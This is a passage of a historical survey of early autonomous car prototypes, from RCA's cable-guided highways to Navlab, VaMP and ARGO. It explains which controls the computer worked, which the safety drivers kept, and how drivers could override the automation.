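# Division of control between machine and human in early autonomous vehicle prototypes

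## The driving task and the first cars to automate it

Early autonomous vehicle prototypes were research cars, built between the 1950s and about 2012, in which a machine operated some or all of the controls. Most carried somebody in the driver's seat who steered, worked the pedals, or kept watch and took over when the machine failed, though newspapers called many of them driverless. The division of work between person and machine varied from car to car. The oldest of these cars followed electric cables under the road surface. From 1977 engineers began to use cameras, and later radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so that cars could drive on roads that had not been specially prepared.

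### What a driver does

Driving involves several tasks at once. The driver steers, controls speed with the accelerator and brake, watches for other vehicles, people and objects in the road, and decides on manoeuvres such as overtaking a lorry or taking the next exit. The driver also has to cope with failures, such as those of a tyre or the car's electronics.

Two of these jobs involve moving the car's controls. Steering control, also called lateral control, means turning the wheel to keep the car in its lane or move it to another. Speed control, or longitudinal control, means using the throttle and brake to set the speed and the distance to the car ahead. A machine can take over either one alone. In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. A few years later the University of the Bundeswehr Munich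 tried the reverse in its Mercedes, VaMP. According to the group's page, *Achievements with test vehicle VaMP 1994*, the car controlled its speed automatically while a human steered, which kept him "in the loop".

Some engineers thought these two jobs were nearly all of driving. In *Comments on an Electronic Highway*, George Brown, head of research at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), wrote that "complete control" of a vehicle in its simplest form needs only two functions, holding the lane and keeping a proper distance from the vehicle in front. This definition fits a car that follows a single lane of motorway from one end to the other, but it does not cover fallen branches, decisions to overtake, or electronic failures.

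Even within speed control, moving a pedal is easier than working out how far and how fast to move it. A motor or a hydraulic valve can do the moving, but first the driver or the machine has to know the gap to the car ahead, how quickly it is closing, how well the tyres grip and, preferably, whether the driver in front is about to brake. Firebird III, a gas-turbine experimental car that General Motors first ran in 1958, had a system named Cruisecontrol that held any speed the driver set. The company's description mentions no device for measuring the distance to other traffic, so the driver still had to notice slower vehicles and brake.

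General Motors also built a car in which machinery moved the steering, throttle and brakes but a human made all the driving decisions. Its researchers demonstrated the test car, which had no steering wheel, in April 1958. The driver pushed a small stick forward to accelerate, pulled it back to brake and moved it sideways to turn. Only wires connected the stick to the steering, throttle and brakes. A computer changed the steering ratio with speed so that a sudden twitch at high speed would not cause a skid. The company named the system Unicontrol and described it in *Flight of the Firebirds* (1959), a booklet for its employees.

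With a warning buzzer, the equipment detects that the car is too close to something, but the driver has to brake. Steering or speed control is automatic only when the equipment both takes the measurement and moves the wheel or pedal in response, without human action. By that test, several famous early demonstrations automated less than their reputation suggests.

### Cars guided from the road

Nearly all of them used a method from RCA's laboratories in Princeton, New Jersey. Zworykin and Flory explained the steering part in *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*. A cable down the centre of the lane carries a high-frequency current, and a pickup coil on each side of the car receives the signal. A circuit subtracts one coil's reading from the other. The readings are equal when the car is centred over the cable. If the car drifts, one reading grows and the other shrinks. The sign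 of the difference gives the direction of the error, and its size gives the amount. This difference drives the power steering until the readings are equal again.

To control speed, the system needed the road to detect cars. Engineers buried a row of wire loops, each about the size of a car, and a roadside circuit registered the change in a loop when a vehicle passed over it. The circuit then made the road behind that vehicle transmit a signal, a "flying tail" that a following car could pick up even if the car in front had no equipment. The length of the tail set the minimum distance between cars, and highway staff could adjust it for traffic or weather.

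Equipment in the road therefore did much of the sensing. RCA preferred this because highway staff could maintain the equipment. But the loops responded to the metal in a vehicle, so they would have missed a pedestrian or a wooden crate. Zworykin and Flory expected a car to follow the cable "with no wavering", but a civil engineer who commented on their paper pointed out that if the system steered only the front wheels, uneven braking could produce enough sideways force to break the guidance.

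Zworykin and Flory chose to start with these two jobs because they thought motorway driving was already mechanical. They argued that the driver is "reduced essentially to an automaton" who makes small corrections to steering and speed, and grows careless or drowsy doing it. They thought it better to give that work to a machine, but did not discuss what the driver would do with the freed attention.

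General Motors presented the idea to the public at its 1956 Motorama show, before it had a working system. The driver of its Firebird II could in theory let go of the steering handles on a special highway and leave the car to an "electronic brain". GM acknowledged in its booklet that the system was not operative and that the instruments in the driver's compartment were simulated.

RCA's demonstration of 10 October 1957, on a few hundred feet of new highway outside Lincoln, Nebraska, had the reverse problem: it used a real road but no automatic car. The loops, tail signals and guide cable all worked, but RCA's own magazine, Electronic Age (1958), reported that the test car showed its steering error on a meter and had a buzzer and warning lights instead of automatic braking. Hicks (2021), in *Hands off the wheel*, described a Chevrolet that held a straight course there with its windshield blacked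 out, but a person was steering it by instrument. Autocar later wrote that the Nebraska system let cars steer themselves, but RCA's account is more reliable, and Electronic Age (1960) described the control equipment used there as "simulated".

The first of these cars to steer itself ran on General Motors' test track a few months later. In January 1958 two of the company's researchers, Joseph Bidwell and Roy Cataldo, buried a cable there and mounted probes under a test car's front bumper. A computer in the glove box turned the probe signals into steering commands, and within weeks the press was photographing a driver with both hands in the air. The system automated only the steering. Firebird III combined automatic steering, called Autoguide, with Cruisecontrol, but it still had no way to keep its distance from the car ahead. General Motors claimed only that the two systems together approached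 what full automatic control would need.

In 1960, General Motors brought two cars to a track that RCA had built at Princeton, where signals from the road controlled the steering, accelerator and brake. One car followed an ordinary car around a single-lane oval, accelerating, braking and keeping to the centre of the lane without help from the engineer in the driver's seat. The tail of signals behind each car was about 200 feet long, or a little over two seconds of travel at 60 miles an hour. In another run the driver's seat was empty, and the car stopped by itself behind a parked one. A journalist who rode beside the empty seat described "an eerie sensation" in a 1962 account reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Dream Cars of the Future, Circa 1962* (2018), which gives the length of the track as a quarter of a mile.

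The Princeton demonstration was the strongest result of the road-guided period, but its conditions were limited. There was only one lane, so no car had to change lanes, and the organisers knew which cars would be on it. General Motors' report on the controls, *Automatic car controls for electronic highways* (1960), presented the system mainly as a way for engineers to get a realistic look at the problems. The engineer in the seat was an early example of a safety driver, who watches a test car's automation from the controls and takes over when needed. Ohio State University's car of the 1960s also had a safety driver. That car turned, braked and accelerated by itself, but according to Zwischengas' *Self-driving cars 50 years ago* (2017), the driver had a brake pedal for emergencies and a button to switch between automatic and manual control.

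The Engineer's *July 1960 an automatically fast lane to the future* recounts a July 1960 lecture on the scheme by Leslie Flory of RCA at the British government's Road Research Laboratory. Flory proposed introducing it in stages. The road would first only inform the driver, then warn of danger, and finally take physical control, either all the time or only when the driver failed to respond to a warning. The system in Nebraska had reached the warning stage, and the one in Princeton had reached physical control.

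The laboratory's own car, a Citroën DS19 that it fitted out in the early 1960s, is the one whose automation later accounts most often overstate. Autocar credits it with automatic brake, accelerator and steering, but the evidence closest to the project supports only the steering. The laboratory's report, *The automatic steering of vehicles* (Cardew, 1970), summarised the equipment as a servo that turned the front wheels to follow a buried cable. A press report, *Test Of Robot Car*, described Cardew's public run around a three-mile figure-of-eight track. The car kept its own course with a slight weave while he rested his palms on the windscreen, then in his lap, and later held a newspaper open in front of him. As far as these accounts show, he still operated the pedals himself.

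Some accounts may credit the Citroën with automatic brakes because its brakes would have been easy to automate. The laboratory chose the car because one high-pressure hydraulic system served the steering, the brakes and the gear change, as the Science Museum's *Citroen type DS19 automatically guided motor car* explains. Classic & Sports Car's *Self-driving Citroën DS* quotes a curator who says that the researchers had motorways and trunk roads in mind, with a human still in control in towns and on minor roads. They never perfected changing lanes. In the 1970s the laboratory did automate starting and stopping, in a single-deck bus that took its commands from the guide cable and could also be driven normally. Rodwell reported on the bus for the trade press in *Driverless bus nears reality*.

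### Cars guided by cameras

A car guided by a buried cable can go only where the cable has been laid, and every mile of cable costs money. In 1977 the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, built a car that needed no cable. It found its lane using two roof-mounted cameras that picked out the road markings and an onboard computer that processed the images. According to Nedelea's *The Self-Driving Car Story Started Earlier Than You Think*, the car reached at most 30 km/h, ran only on a closed test track, and could not adapt to other vehicles. In that last respect it was less capable than the Princeton cars, which had kept their distance from one another.

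Carnegie Mellon's Navlab programme began in the 1980s with a Chevrolet van full of computers that could reach about 20 miles an hour. Its best-known car, Navlab 5, crossed the United States in 1995 with about 98 per cent of the steering automatic, according to *Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems* (Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues, 2014).

In Munich, Ernst Dickmanns and his team fitted a Mercedes van, VaMoRs, with cameras and with automatic steering, throttle and brakes. In 1987 it drove more than 20 kilometres, at up to about 60 miles an hour, on a stretch of autobahn not yet open to traffic. Its successor, the saloon VaMP, came out of PROMETHEUS, a European research programme that ran from 1987 to 1995 and involved more than 600 companies. In 1994 VaMP and a sister car drove in normal traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h. They could change lanes, but a safety driver had to confirm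 each change by hand, according to Bengler and colleagues. The following year VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, about 95 per cent of the way in automatic mode.

The American automated highway programme partly returned to guidance built into the road. Congress approved 650 million dollars for it in 1991, and at its 1997 demonstration on Interstate 15 in San Diego, some cars steered by cameras while others followed magnets in the pavement. The University of Parma's ARGO, a Lancia saloon, relied on inexpensive cameras instead. In 1998 it covered about 1,200 miles of ordinary Italian roads, mostly hands-free.

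DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held three contests for vehicles with no human at the controls, all on courses closed to the public. None of the 15 vehicles in the 2004 desert race got further than about seven miles. Five finished in 2005, and the 2007 contest took place in a mock town with moving traffic. Google hired several of the competitors when it started a self-driving project in 2009, and it tested the technology on public roads with a safety driver back in the driver's seat.

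The table lists the main cars by the controls the computer operated, excluding any that were simulated or only signalled to the driver.

| Car | Year | Controls worked by the computer | The human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Firebird II | 1956 | None; simulated instruments | Drove the car |
| RCA test car, Nebraska | 1957 | None; meter, buzzer and lights | Steered and braked on the signals |
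| General Motors cable-guided test car | 1958 | Steering | In the driver's seat, hands off the wheel |
| General Motors Firebird III | 1958 | Steering over a cable; holding a preset speed | In the driver's seat with a control stick |
| General Motors and RCA cars, Princeton | 1960 | Steering, accelerator, brake | Engineer in the driver's seat, or seat empty |
| Road Research Laboratory Citroën DS19 | Early 1960s | Steering (Autocar adds brake and accelerator) | In the driver's seat, hands free |
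| Ohio State University car | 1960s | Steering, accelerator, brake | Driver with emergency brake and mode button |
| Tsukuba camera car | 1977 | Steering by road markings | Researchers ran it on a closed track |
| Munich van VaMoRs | 1987 | Steering, throttle, brake | Researchers ran it on an unopened autobahn |
| Munich car VaMP | 1994–95 | Steering, throttle, brake | Safety driver, who confirmed lane changes in 1994 |
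| Navlab 5 | 1995 | Steering | Researchers worked throttle and brake |
| ARGO | 1998 | Steering | In the driver's seat, hands mostly free |
| DARPA race vehicles | 2004–07 | Steering, throttle, brake | No one at the controls |
| Google's cars | From 2009 | Steering, throttle, brake | Safety driver |

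## Which controls the computer worked and which the human kept

Navlab 5 and ARGO automated only the steering, and the people in the front seats worked the pedals. VaMP's computers worked the steering, throttle and brake, but its safety driver made many of the decisions, such as how fast to go and when to change lanes.

### The equipment in the three cars

Navlab 5 was a 1990 Pontiac minivan that the parts maker Delco salvaged from the junk heap and gave to Carnegie Mellon. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) contains the recollections of Todd Jochem, who crossed the country in Navlab 5 with his colleague Dean Pomerleau. The team built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000. The minivan carried one computer, a colour camera just below the rear-view mirror, a GPS receiver and a gyroscope, and an electric motor turned the steering wheel. All the equipment drew its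 power from the cigarette lighter.

The GPS receiver measured only speed. The US government then deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so a cheap receiver could not fix the car's position accurately, and Jochem recalled that there were no maps to use with a position anyway. Getting the speed from GPS also meant the team did not have to wire anything into the car. *PANS* (Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues, 1995) describes the equipment as a portable platform for any passenger vehicle and reports more than 6,000 miles of automatic steering in six months. The equipment could not press the pedals. On the cross-country drive, the researchers handled the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

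ARGO had a similar layout. *The ARGO Autonomous Vehicle's Vision and Control Systems* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 1999) lists two cameras and a speedometer as its only sensors. The computer controlled the car through a "single mechanical device", a stepping motor joined to the steering column by a belt. The team planned a later vehicle with automatic control of "both the steering wheel and the speed", so ARGO's driver must have set the speed. When the paper describes automatic mode as full control of the vehicle's trajectory, "trajectory" must therefore mean the car's path over the ground.

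The speed that the driver chose also affected how well the computer steered. ARGO's computer estimated how far the car would be from the desired path at a point 1.5 seconds ahead, but never nearer than 12.5 metres or farther than about 33. It multiplied this error by a gain to get the steering angle. Above 10 km/h the gain fell in inverse proportion to speed, so the same error produced half as much steering at 100 km/h as at 50. Up to about 90 or 95 km/h the team noticed no difference from a human driver. At higher speeds, up to the 123 km/h that ARGO reached on its 1998 tour of Italy, the car tended to oscillate inside its lane.

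ARGO could also follow the vehicle in front, a mode its developers called platooning. The controller only steered towards the leading vehicle, so the driver still had to keep the distance.

VaMP had actuators for all of its controls. The Munich group's page *H.2.4 Sedan car VaMP 1993 – 2004* lists an electric motor on the steering wheel's axle and a modified hydraulic brake. In 1994 the car had four cameras, two facing forward and two back, and up to 60 transputers, microprocessors built to work in parallel. According to Dickmanns in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, this system tracked the lane and up to five other vehicles. VaMP followed the vehicle ahead at a distance that depended on speed, and could brake to a full stop behind it. The group had already demonstrated this with a Daimler-Benz van near Turin in 1991, at up to 60 km/h and without radar.

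### How ALVINN learned to steer from a driver

Navlab 5's steering program was RALPH, short for Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler. Its predecessor, ALVINN, learned to steer by copying a person. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how ALVINN drove Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab, a Chevrolet van.

ALVINN was a neural network, a program whose output depends on the strengths of many connections between simple units. It took in a sensor image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five intermediate units to 30 output units, each of which stood for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The program steered in the direction given by the centre of mass of the activity around the most active output unit, which allowed finer corrections than a choice among 30 fixed settings.

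Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took a computer about six hours to generate. After 45 minutes of training, the network drove a 400-metre path through woods at up to 3.5 miles an hour. Simulating multi-lane or off-road driving would have required a much more complex scene generator, so he then trained the network on the steering of a person driving the van. The training software paired each camera image with the person's steering direction at that moment, then used back-propagation to adjust the network's connections and reduce the difference between its output and the person's choice.

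People keep to the middle of the road, so a network trained only to copy them would have no examples of how to get back from the edge. Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 altered copies of each image, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each copy, it calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the person had been aiming for.

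Long straights caused a different problem, because after enough similar images the network would steer straight ahead everywhere. To prevent this, the software kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time. Each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so the examples of bends survived a long straight. After about 50 rounds of this, or five minutes of driving at around 4 miles an hour, the network could steer the van on its own at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

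A network trained to copy a driver's steering did not learn the driver's reasons for it. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When he examined its intermediate units, he found that it relied heavily on the ditch, which was on the left during the return trip.

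ALVINN usually needed retraining when the road looked different. In his patent for RALPH, *System and method for estimating lateral position*, Pomerleau (1997) put the retraining time at about two minutes and judged that too long for a vehicle moving at 55 miles an hour. The car would travel nearly two miles in that time, and a person would have to steer the whole way.

### How RALPH found the steering direction

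RALPH needed no training from a driver beyond a starting example of a centred car. Pomerleau (1995) divided RALPH's steering into three steps: sampling the camera image, finding the curvature of the road, and finding the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

The program first cut a trapezoid out of the camera image. The trapezoid covered a strip of road of constant width, for example 12 feet, and narrowed toward the far end because of perspective. Its far edge lay where the car would be in 2.5 seconds, which is 220 feet (67 metres) ahead at 60 miles an hour. The program averaged blocks of pixels in the trapezoid to make a small grid, typically 32 columns by 30 rows. Because each row covered the same width of road, the grid showed the road as if from above, with the lane lines parallel instead of converging.

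On a straight road those lines were vertical in the grid, and on a bend they curved. RALPH measured the bend by trying to straighten them. On a bend of radius r, the lane at a distance d ahead lies about d²/(2r) to one side, which is about 8 feet at a distance of 220 feet if the radius is 3,000 feet. With the right radius, the program could make the lines vertical by sliding each row sideways to match. It did not know the radius, so it tried nine: the one that had worked best on the previous image and four on either side of it.

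To compare the nine attempts, the program added up the brightness in each column. With the right radius, a painted line fell into one or two columns, whose totals differed sharply from their neighbours', while a wrong radius spread the line over several columns, so the totals changed gradually. The program scored each attempt by adding the five largest differences between adjacent columns, and kept the radius with the highest score. If the best radius was at the end of the range, it tried more radii.

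The best attempt left a single row of 32 totals, a profile of the road's brightness from left to right. RALPH compared this with a template, a stored profile of the road as it looked with the car in the centre of the lane. It shifted the profile left and right in steps of about a centimetre and calculated how well each version matched the template. The size of the best-matching shift gave the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and its direction showed which side the car was on.

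The program then combined the curvature and the offset into a steering command. Pomerleau left the formula out of the patent and referred readers to a 1986 article on curvature-based guidance that Dickmanns co-wrote.

This method worked with any feature that ran along the road, including oil stains, ruts and tyre tracks in snow. It also let the template change without a human teacher. While the match was good, each new template combined 99 per cent of the old one with 1 per cent of the current profile. If the match became very poor, the program tried any templates in its library. It also built a spare template from the far part of the image and updated it much faster, giving the newest view a weight of about 25 per cent. A template of the shaded road was therefore ready when the car drove from sunlight into deep shade.

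RALPH could send its steering command to a motor or use it to warn a human driver. To warn the driver, it would compare the command with the driver's own steering and sound an alarm if the two diverged. Pomerleau thought this use might have the greatest potential in the short term. He and Jochem later founded a company to sell a version that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they left their lane. These drivers kept all the controls, although the computer took the same measurements as in Navlab 5.

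### The case for automating steering first

Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) quotes Pomerleau's recollection that the team expected the path to autonomy to be "a gradual one." The researchers thought it more practical to add functions to cars over time than to rebuild every road. Steering is an attractive first function because cameras can find lane markings easily, one cheap motor can turn the wheel, and a person who works the pedals still has to watch for obstacles. Each of these arguments has some merit but is weaker than it looks.

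ARGO's timings support the claim that lane markings are easier for a computer to find than vehicles. On its later computer, finding the lane took an average of 4 milliseconds per image. Finding a vehicle ahead took 23 milliseconds, or 9 milliseconds once the program was already tracking one. A lane marking is a bright stripe of nearly constant width on a darker surface, and it moves little from one image to the next. To find vehicles, ARGO's program searched for symmetrical shapes, but Broggi and colleagues show a scene in which a building was more symmetrical than the car.

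On real roads, lane markings were often poor, missing or hard to see. Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues (1995), in *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures*, collected images of wet pavement, severely worn markings, an unpaved road and California freeways with reflectors in place of paint. On Navlab 5's trip, the researchers had to steer for a time because of newly paved roads without markings, low sun and shadows. At tunnel exits, ARGO's camera images were completely saturated for a tenth to a fifth of a second. VaMP had trouble with German roadworks, where temporary yellow lines overrule the white ones. The two colors looked the same in its black-and-white images, so the safety driver had to take over until the end of the site.

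The expensive part of automating speed control is detecting what is ahead, and Navlab 5 avoided that expense by leaving the job to two researchers. Dickmanns wrote that VaMP's experimental vision system cost more than the car it was in. The steering motor was cheap, but that is a weak reason for automating steering first, because moving a pedal is cheap too.

RALPH tracked features that ran along the road and could not detect obstacles, so the person on the pedals had to watch for them. According to Carnegie Mellon, RALPH could even use the position of the car ahead to find the centre of the lane, but its method included no way to slow the minivan for that car. In his earlier work on ALVINN, Pomerleau had trained a separate network on images from a laser rangefinder to steer the van around obstacles. When that network's output was a sharp turn, it overrode the network that followed the road.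 Navlab 5 had one camera and no rangefinder.

It is less clear that working the pedals keeps a person attentive. On an empty motorway the accelerator needs only occasional adjustment, while the wheel needs constant small corrections. The Munich group later switched to automatic speed control with a human at the wheel, and gave the aim as "achieving better attention" on its page *X.2 VaMP achievements (1993 – 2004)*. The page reports no measurements of attention, so it shows only that an experienced team disagreed with the steering-first argument.

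Crash statistics offered another reason to begin with steering. Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues counted about 1.21 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 1992 in which a single vehicle ran off the road. These killed 14,031 people, about 41 per cent of deaths inside vehicles that year. Many of the drivers had been distracted, drowsy or drunk, and a computer that holds the lane would help them. But automatic steering alone does little about other causes the report lists, such as excessive speed, icy roads, burst tyres and swerves around obstacles. A warning might be enough for a driver who is merely distracted.

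Another argument against automating steering before the pedals is that steering errors become dangerous faster, which leaves the driver less time to react. VaMP was 1.89 metres wide, so in a 3.7-metre lane it had about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 100 km/h, a car pointing 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane uses up that space in about a second. A car going 5 km/h too fast gains only 1.4 metres a second on the car in front.

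Carnegie Mellon soon moved beyond automating only the steering. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a scenario in which automated vehicles also controlled their speed and headway, changed lanes and detected obstacles.

### Who decided to change lanes

Dickmanns' longer account shows that in 1994 VaMP's computer and safety driver shared each lane change decision, although the Munich group credits the car with "autonomous lane change decisions". The computer found an opportunity and prompted the driver for permission. The driver checked the traffic and consented by setting the indicator, and the car then changed lanes by itself.

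He describes one case on a busy three-lane motorway near Paris, where VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane. The rear cameras showed that the centre lane was free, the computer requested a lane change, and the safety driver set the left indicator. As VaMP began to move over and accelerate, the bus pulled into the centre lane too. The computer continued the lane change but eased off the throttle and settled in behind the bus. It then found the left lane free and made another request. After the driver signalled, VaMP moved over and overtook the bus. Once the rear cameras showed the bus far enough behind, VaMP returned to the right by the same procedure.

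The computer detected when a lane change was possible, checked the lane behind, and adjusted when the bus moved unexpectedly. The driver could still prevent any lane change by not using the indicator.

For the drive to Odense in November 1995 the group moved part of the vision work to new PowerPC processors, each with about ten times the computing power of a transputer. The new system processed images twice as fast but used only the forward cameras. Without a view to the rear, the computer could not tell whether a faster car was coming up in the next lane. The safety driver now had to check behind, decide when to change lanes, and set the indicator to start the manoeuvre. The Munich page *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports more than 400 such lane changes.

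| Part of the lane change | Near Paris, 1994 | Munich to Odense, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing it | Computer | Safety driver |
| Checking traffic behind | Computer, then safety driver | Safety driver |
| Meaning of the indicator | Consent to the computer's request | Command to begin |
| Steering into the new lane | Computer | Computer |

The computer worked the same controls in both years. The 400 lane changes were a large test of the steering, but the computer did less of each one than it had near Paris in 1994, because the human now judged when it was safe to change lanes.

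Speed control on the Odense trip was divided in a similar way. The safety driver set a desired speed, and the computer worked the throttle and brake to reach it or to stay behind slower traffic. On one stretch of the northern German plain, the car braked automatically from 120 to 60 km/h behind a truck. The safety driver responded by setting the desired speed to 160, then 170, then 180 km/h, and the computer carried out each change.

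### Stopping distance at 180 km/h

The choice of speed mattered because VaMP's cameras did not cover enough road ahead for the car to stop from its highest speeds. The Munich group gives the cameras' range as up to about 100 metres. Under steady braking, a car's stopping distance is d = v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 180 km/h (50 metres per second), assuming firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, that distance is 2,500/14, or about 179 metres.

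VaMP could therefore not have stopped for a stationary obstacle that came into view at 100 metres. If it had braked at once, it would have reached the obstacle at about 119 km/h. Even with harder braking, at 9.8 metres per second squared, about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, the car would have needed 128 metres to stop.

By the same formula, the highest speed at which the car can stop within 100 metres is the square root of 2 × 7 × 100, or 37.4 metres per second (about 135 km/h). This allows no time to detect the obstacle or start braking. A one-second delay would lower the limit to about 112 km/h. At 130 km/h, the French speed limit and VaMP's top speed near Paris, braking takes 93 metres, which leaves 7 metres, or a fifth of a second, to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes.

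Moving traffic is much easier to brake for, because the distance needed depends on the difference in speed. If VaMP at 180 km/h came up behind a lorry doing a steady 80, it would need to lose 100 km/h, and the gap would shrink by only about 55 metres as it slowed. The cameras had enough range for that. The danger was a stationary queue, a broken-down car or a lost load. A lost load might have been the hardest to detect, since the most distinctive feature for VaMP's software was the dark area underneath a vehicle.

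According to the group's account of the drive, the safety driver was in charge of "early detection of obstacles far away" at the top speed. With a reaction time of one second, the driver would have had to spot a stationary obstacle 229 metres ahead, more than twice the range of the cameras. The log shows a manual interruption of automatic driving a few moments after the desired speed went up to 180 km/h. Dickmanns suggests that the safety driver may not have trusted the range of the vision system.

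The cars with automatic steering had even shorter views. RALPH's view ended 67 metres ahead at 60 miles an hour, but a car at that speed needs about 78 metres to stop, including a one-second reaction. ARGO steered by a point no more than about 33 metres ahead, and a stop from 100 km/h takes about 83 metres. Both distances were long enough for steering, since a car can hold its lane by looking a second or two ahead. The shorter view needed for steering is probably a better reason for automating it first than the price of the motor. The distance needed for lane keeping grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed.

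After the Odense drive, the Munich group set a target for its next vision system: one pixel should cover only 5 centimetres of road at 250 to 300 metres. The group used that measure as a guide to how far ahead the system could reliably recognise a lane. If the system could also detect obstacles at that range, the car would have had enough distance to stop from 180 km/h, including about a second of reaction time.

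## How the human took the controls back

On the drive to Odense, VaMP's safety driver broke off automatic driving moments after the desired speed went up to 180 km/h. The engineers of such a car have to decide what the driver touches to take over. They also have to decide how much of the car's electronics can fail without preventing the takeover, because drivers are most likely to want control back when something has failed.

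### Override and its relatives

An override is a human input that takes effect against or instead of the computer's command. If the computer steers right but the driver pulls the wheel left and the car goes left, the driver has overridden the computer. The car keeps moving, now under the driver's control.

An emergency stop only halts the car, so the person who presses the button does not need to know how to drive it or even be inside it.

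Switching the system off stops the computer from controlling the car, and people often do it when nothing has gone wrong. During ARGO's 1998 tour, the team had to switch the system off at toll stations and in queues on busy bypasses. Overbot, a team that built a car for DARPA's desert races, fitted a switch with one position for the computers and one for manual driving. In the manual position, an electromagnet in the throttle received no current, so the computers could not open the throttle, but the pedal still worked.

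In shared control, the person and the computer act on the same control at once, and the car responds to both. A team from Ford, Delphi and Honeywell used a form of this in the Ford pickup it entered in DARPA's 2007 contest. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) describes a circuit that added the computer's throttle command to the signal from the accelerator pedal. A person in the driver's seat could therefore speed the truck up by pressing the pedal, but releasing it did not cancel the computer's command.

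The brake described in Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) also let a person overrule the computer in one direction only. A motor pulled the brake pedal down with a cable, which buckled if someone in the car pressed the pedal further. But the rider could not release the brake while the motor was holding the pedal down.

### Navlab 1

Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab, the Chevrolet van of the 1980s, could return control to a person in several ways. Dowling, Guzikowski and colleagues (1987) explain in *NAVLAB* that they designed its controls assuming the planning software would sometimes fail. Researchers rode at a desk behind the driver. The van had a low gear for experiments at up to 20 km/h and a high gear so that a person could drive it on public roads.

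An electric motor turned the steering column through a toothed belt and pulleys geared down 5 to 1, which increased the motor's torque (its turning force) at the column and reduced its speed. The motor could move the steering from one extreme to the other in two seconds. The engineers chose the gearing so that the motor could turn the column but a person could still overpower it in an emergency.

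The motor's controller compared the steering's actual angle, θ, with the angle the computer had commanded, θc, and applied a torque to reduce the difference. The torque was roughly T = K(θc − θ), where K is a constant, up to the motor's maximum. The engineers wanted tight control of the wheel, which requires a large K. A driver who pulled the wheel away from the commanded angle would therefore have felt nearly the maximum torque after a small movement, and never more than the maximum however far the wheel turned.

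The driver could override the computer by pulling the wheel harder than the motor did, so the override did not depend on any electronics. A much weaker motor could not have steered reliably, but a much stronger one could have left the driver unable to move the wheel after a software error or a fault in the motor's controller. Dowling and colleagues give the motor's current, up to 11 amps, but not its torque, so it is hard to judge how much strength the driver needed.

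Overpowering the motor did not change the computer's command, so the motor would have turned the wheel back to the commanded angle as soon as the driver let go. The driver therefore also needed a way to end automatic driving. The quickest was a light touch on the brake pedal, as in a car with cruise control. A frightened driver reaches for the brake anyway, so this saved the time needed to find a switch.

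Returning the van to manual mode when the driver touched the brake also kept the drive from working against the brakes. The engine drove a hydraulic pump, and an electrical signal to the pump controlled both acceleration and normal braking. The ordinary brakes remained for emergencies. The signal came from the computer in automatic mode and from a foot pedal, which replaced the accelerator, in manual mode. If braking had not changed the mode, the pump could have kept pushing the van forward against the brakes. In manual mode, with the driver's foot on the brake instead of the pedal, the pump would have helped to slow the van.

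An emergency stop button on the dashboard brought the van to a rapid, controlled stop and released the steering so the driver could choose a path as the van slowed. If the motor had kept holding the wheel at the last commanded angle, the van would have followed its last curve until it stopped, even if something was in the way. A separate circuit smoothed the deceleration, which mattered because researchers could stand up inside the van.

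The override circuit used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. It did not depend on software. The engineers rejected sequential logic gates, which store a state, because a voltage spike can change that state and leave the vehicle in the wrong mode. A relay does not respond to a pulse too short to move its contacts. Dowling and colleagues report that the relay circuit "proved to be immune" to the electrical noise and power fluctuations common in vehicles.

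The circuit ran on the van's 12-volt supply, while the computers depended on a generator. If the generator failed, backup units could keep the main computers running for up to 15 minutes, but the amplifiers that powered the steering motor had no backup. The computers could then have kept sending commands to a motor without power. The driver could still take over, because manual driving needed neither the computers nor the generator.

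The van always powered up in manual mode and in neutral. Otherwise, it might have set off on an old command when power returned after a failure.

An operator could also intervene from an onboard console with a keyboard and screen. The planning computer directed the van by sending a series of circular arcs to the controller, the computer that moved the steering and the drive. The controller also accepted arcs from the console and gave the console priority. It rejected commands that exceeded the vehicle's current limits, and it handled stop commands before less urgent work. The console was useful when the planner had chosen a bad path, but not when the controller had crashed.

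| Fault | How a person could regain control | What still had to work |
|---|---|---|
| The planning computer chose a bad path | Send a command from the console | The controller and its software |
| The controller crashed | Touch the brake, or use the mode switch or emergency stop | The relays and the 12-volt supply |
| The generator failed | Touch the brake or use the mode switch | The relays and the 12-volt supply |
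| The relays failed while the motor was steering | Overpower the motor and use the ordinary brakes | The steering column and the brakes |

### ARGO and VaMP

ARGO's computer controlled only the steering, so its driver braked routinely during automatic driving. If touching the brake had switched the system off, as in Navlab 1, the driver would have had to restart it after braking for each slower vehicle. That may be why ARGO had a separate emergency pedal that gave the driver control. Mazzola (1999) reports in *ARGO* that the pedal was near the clutch, where the driver could press it with the left foot while using the right for the accelerator and brake.

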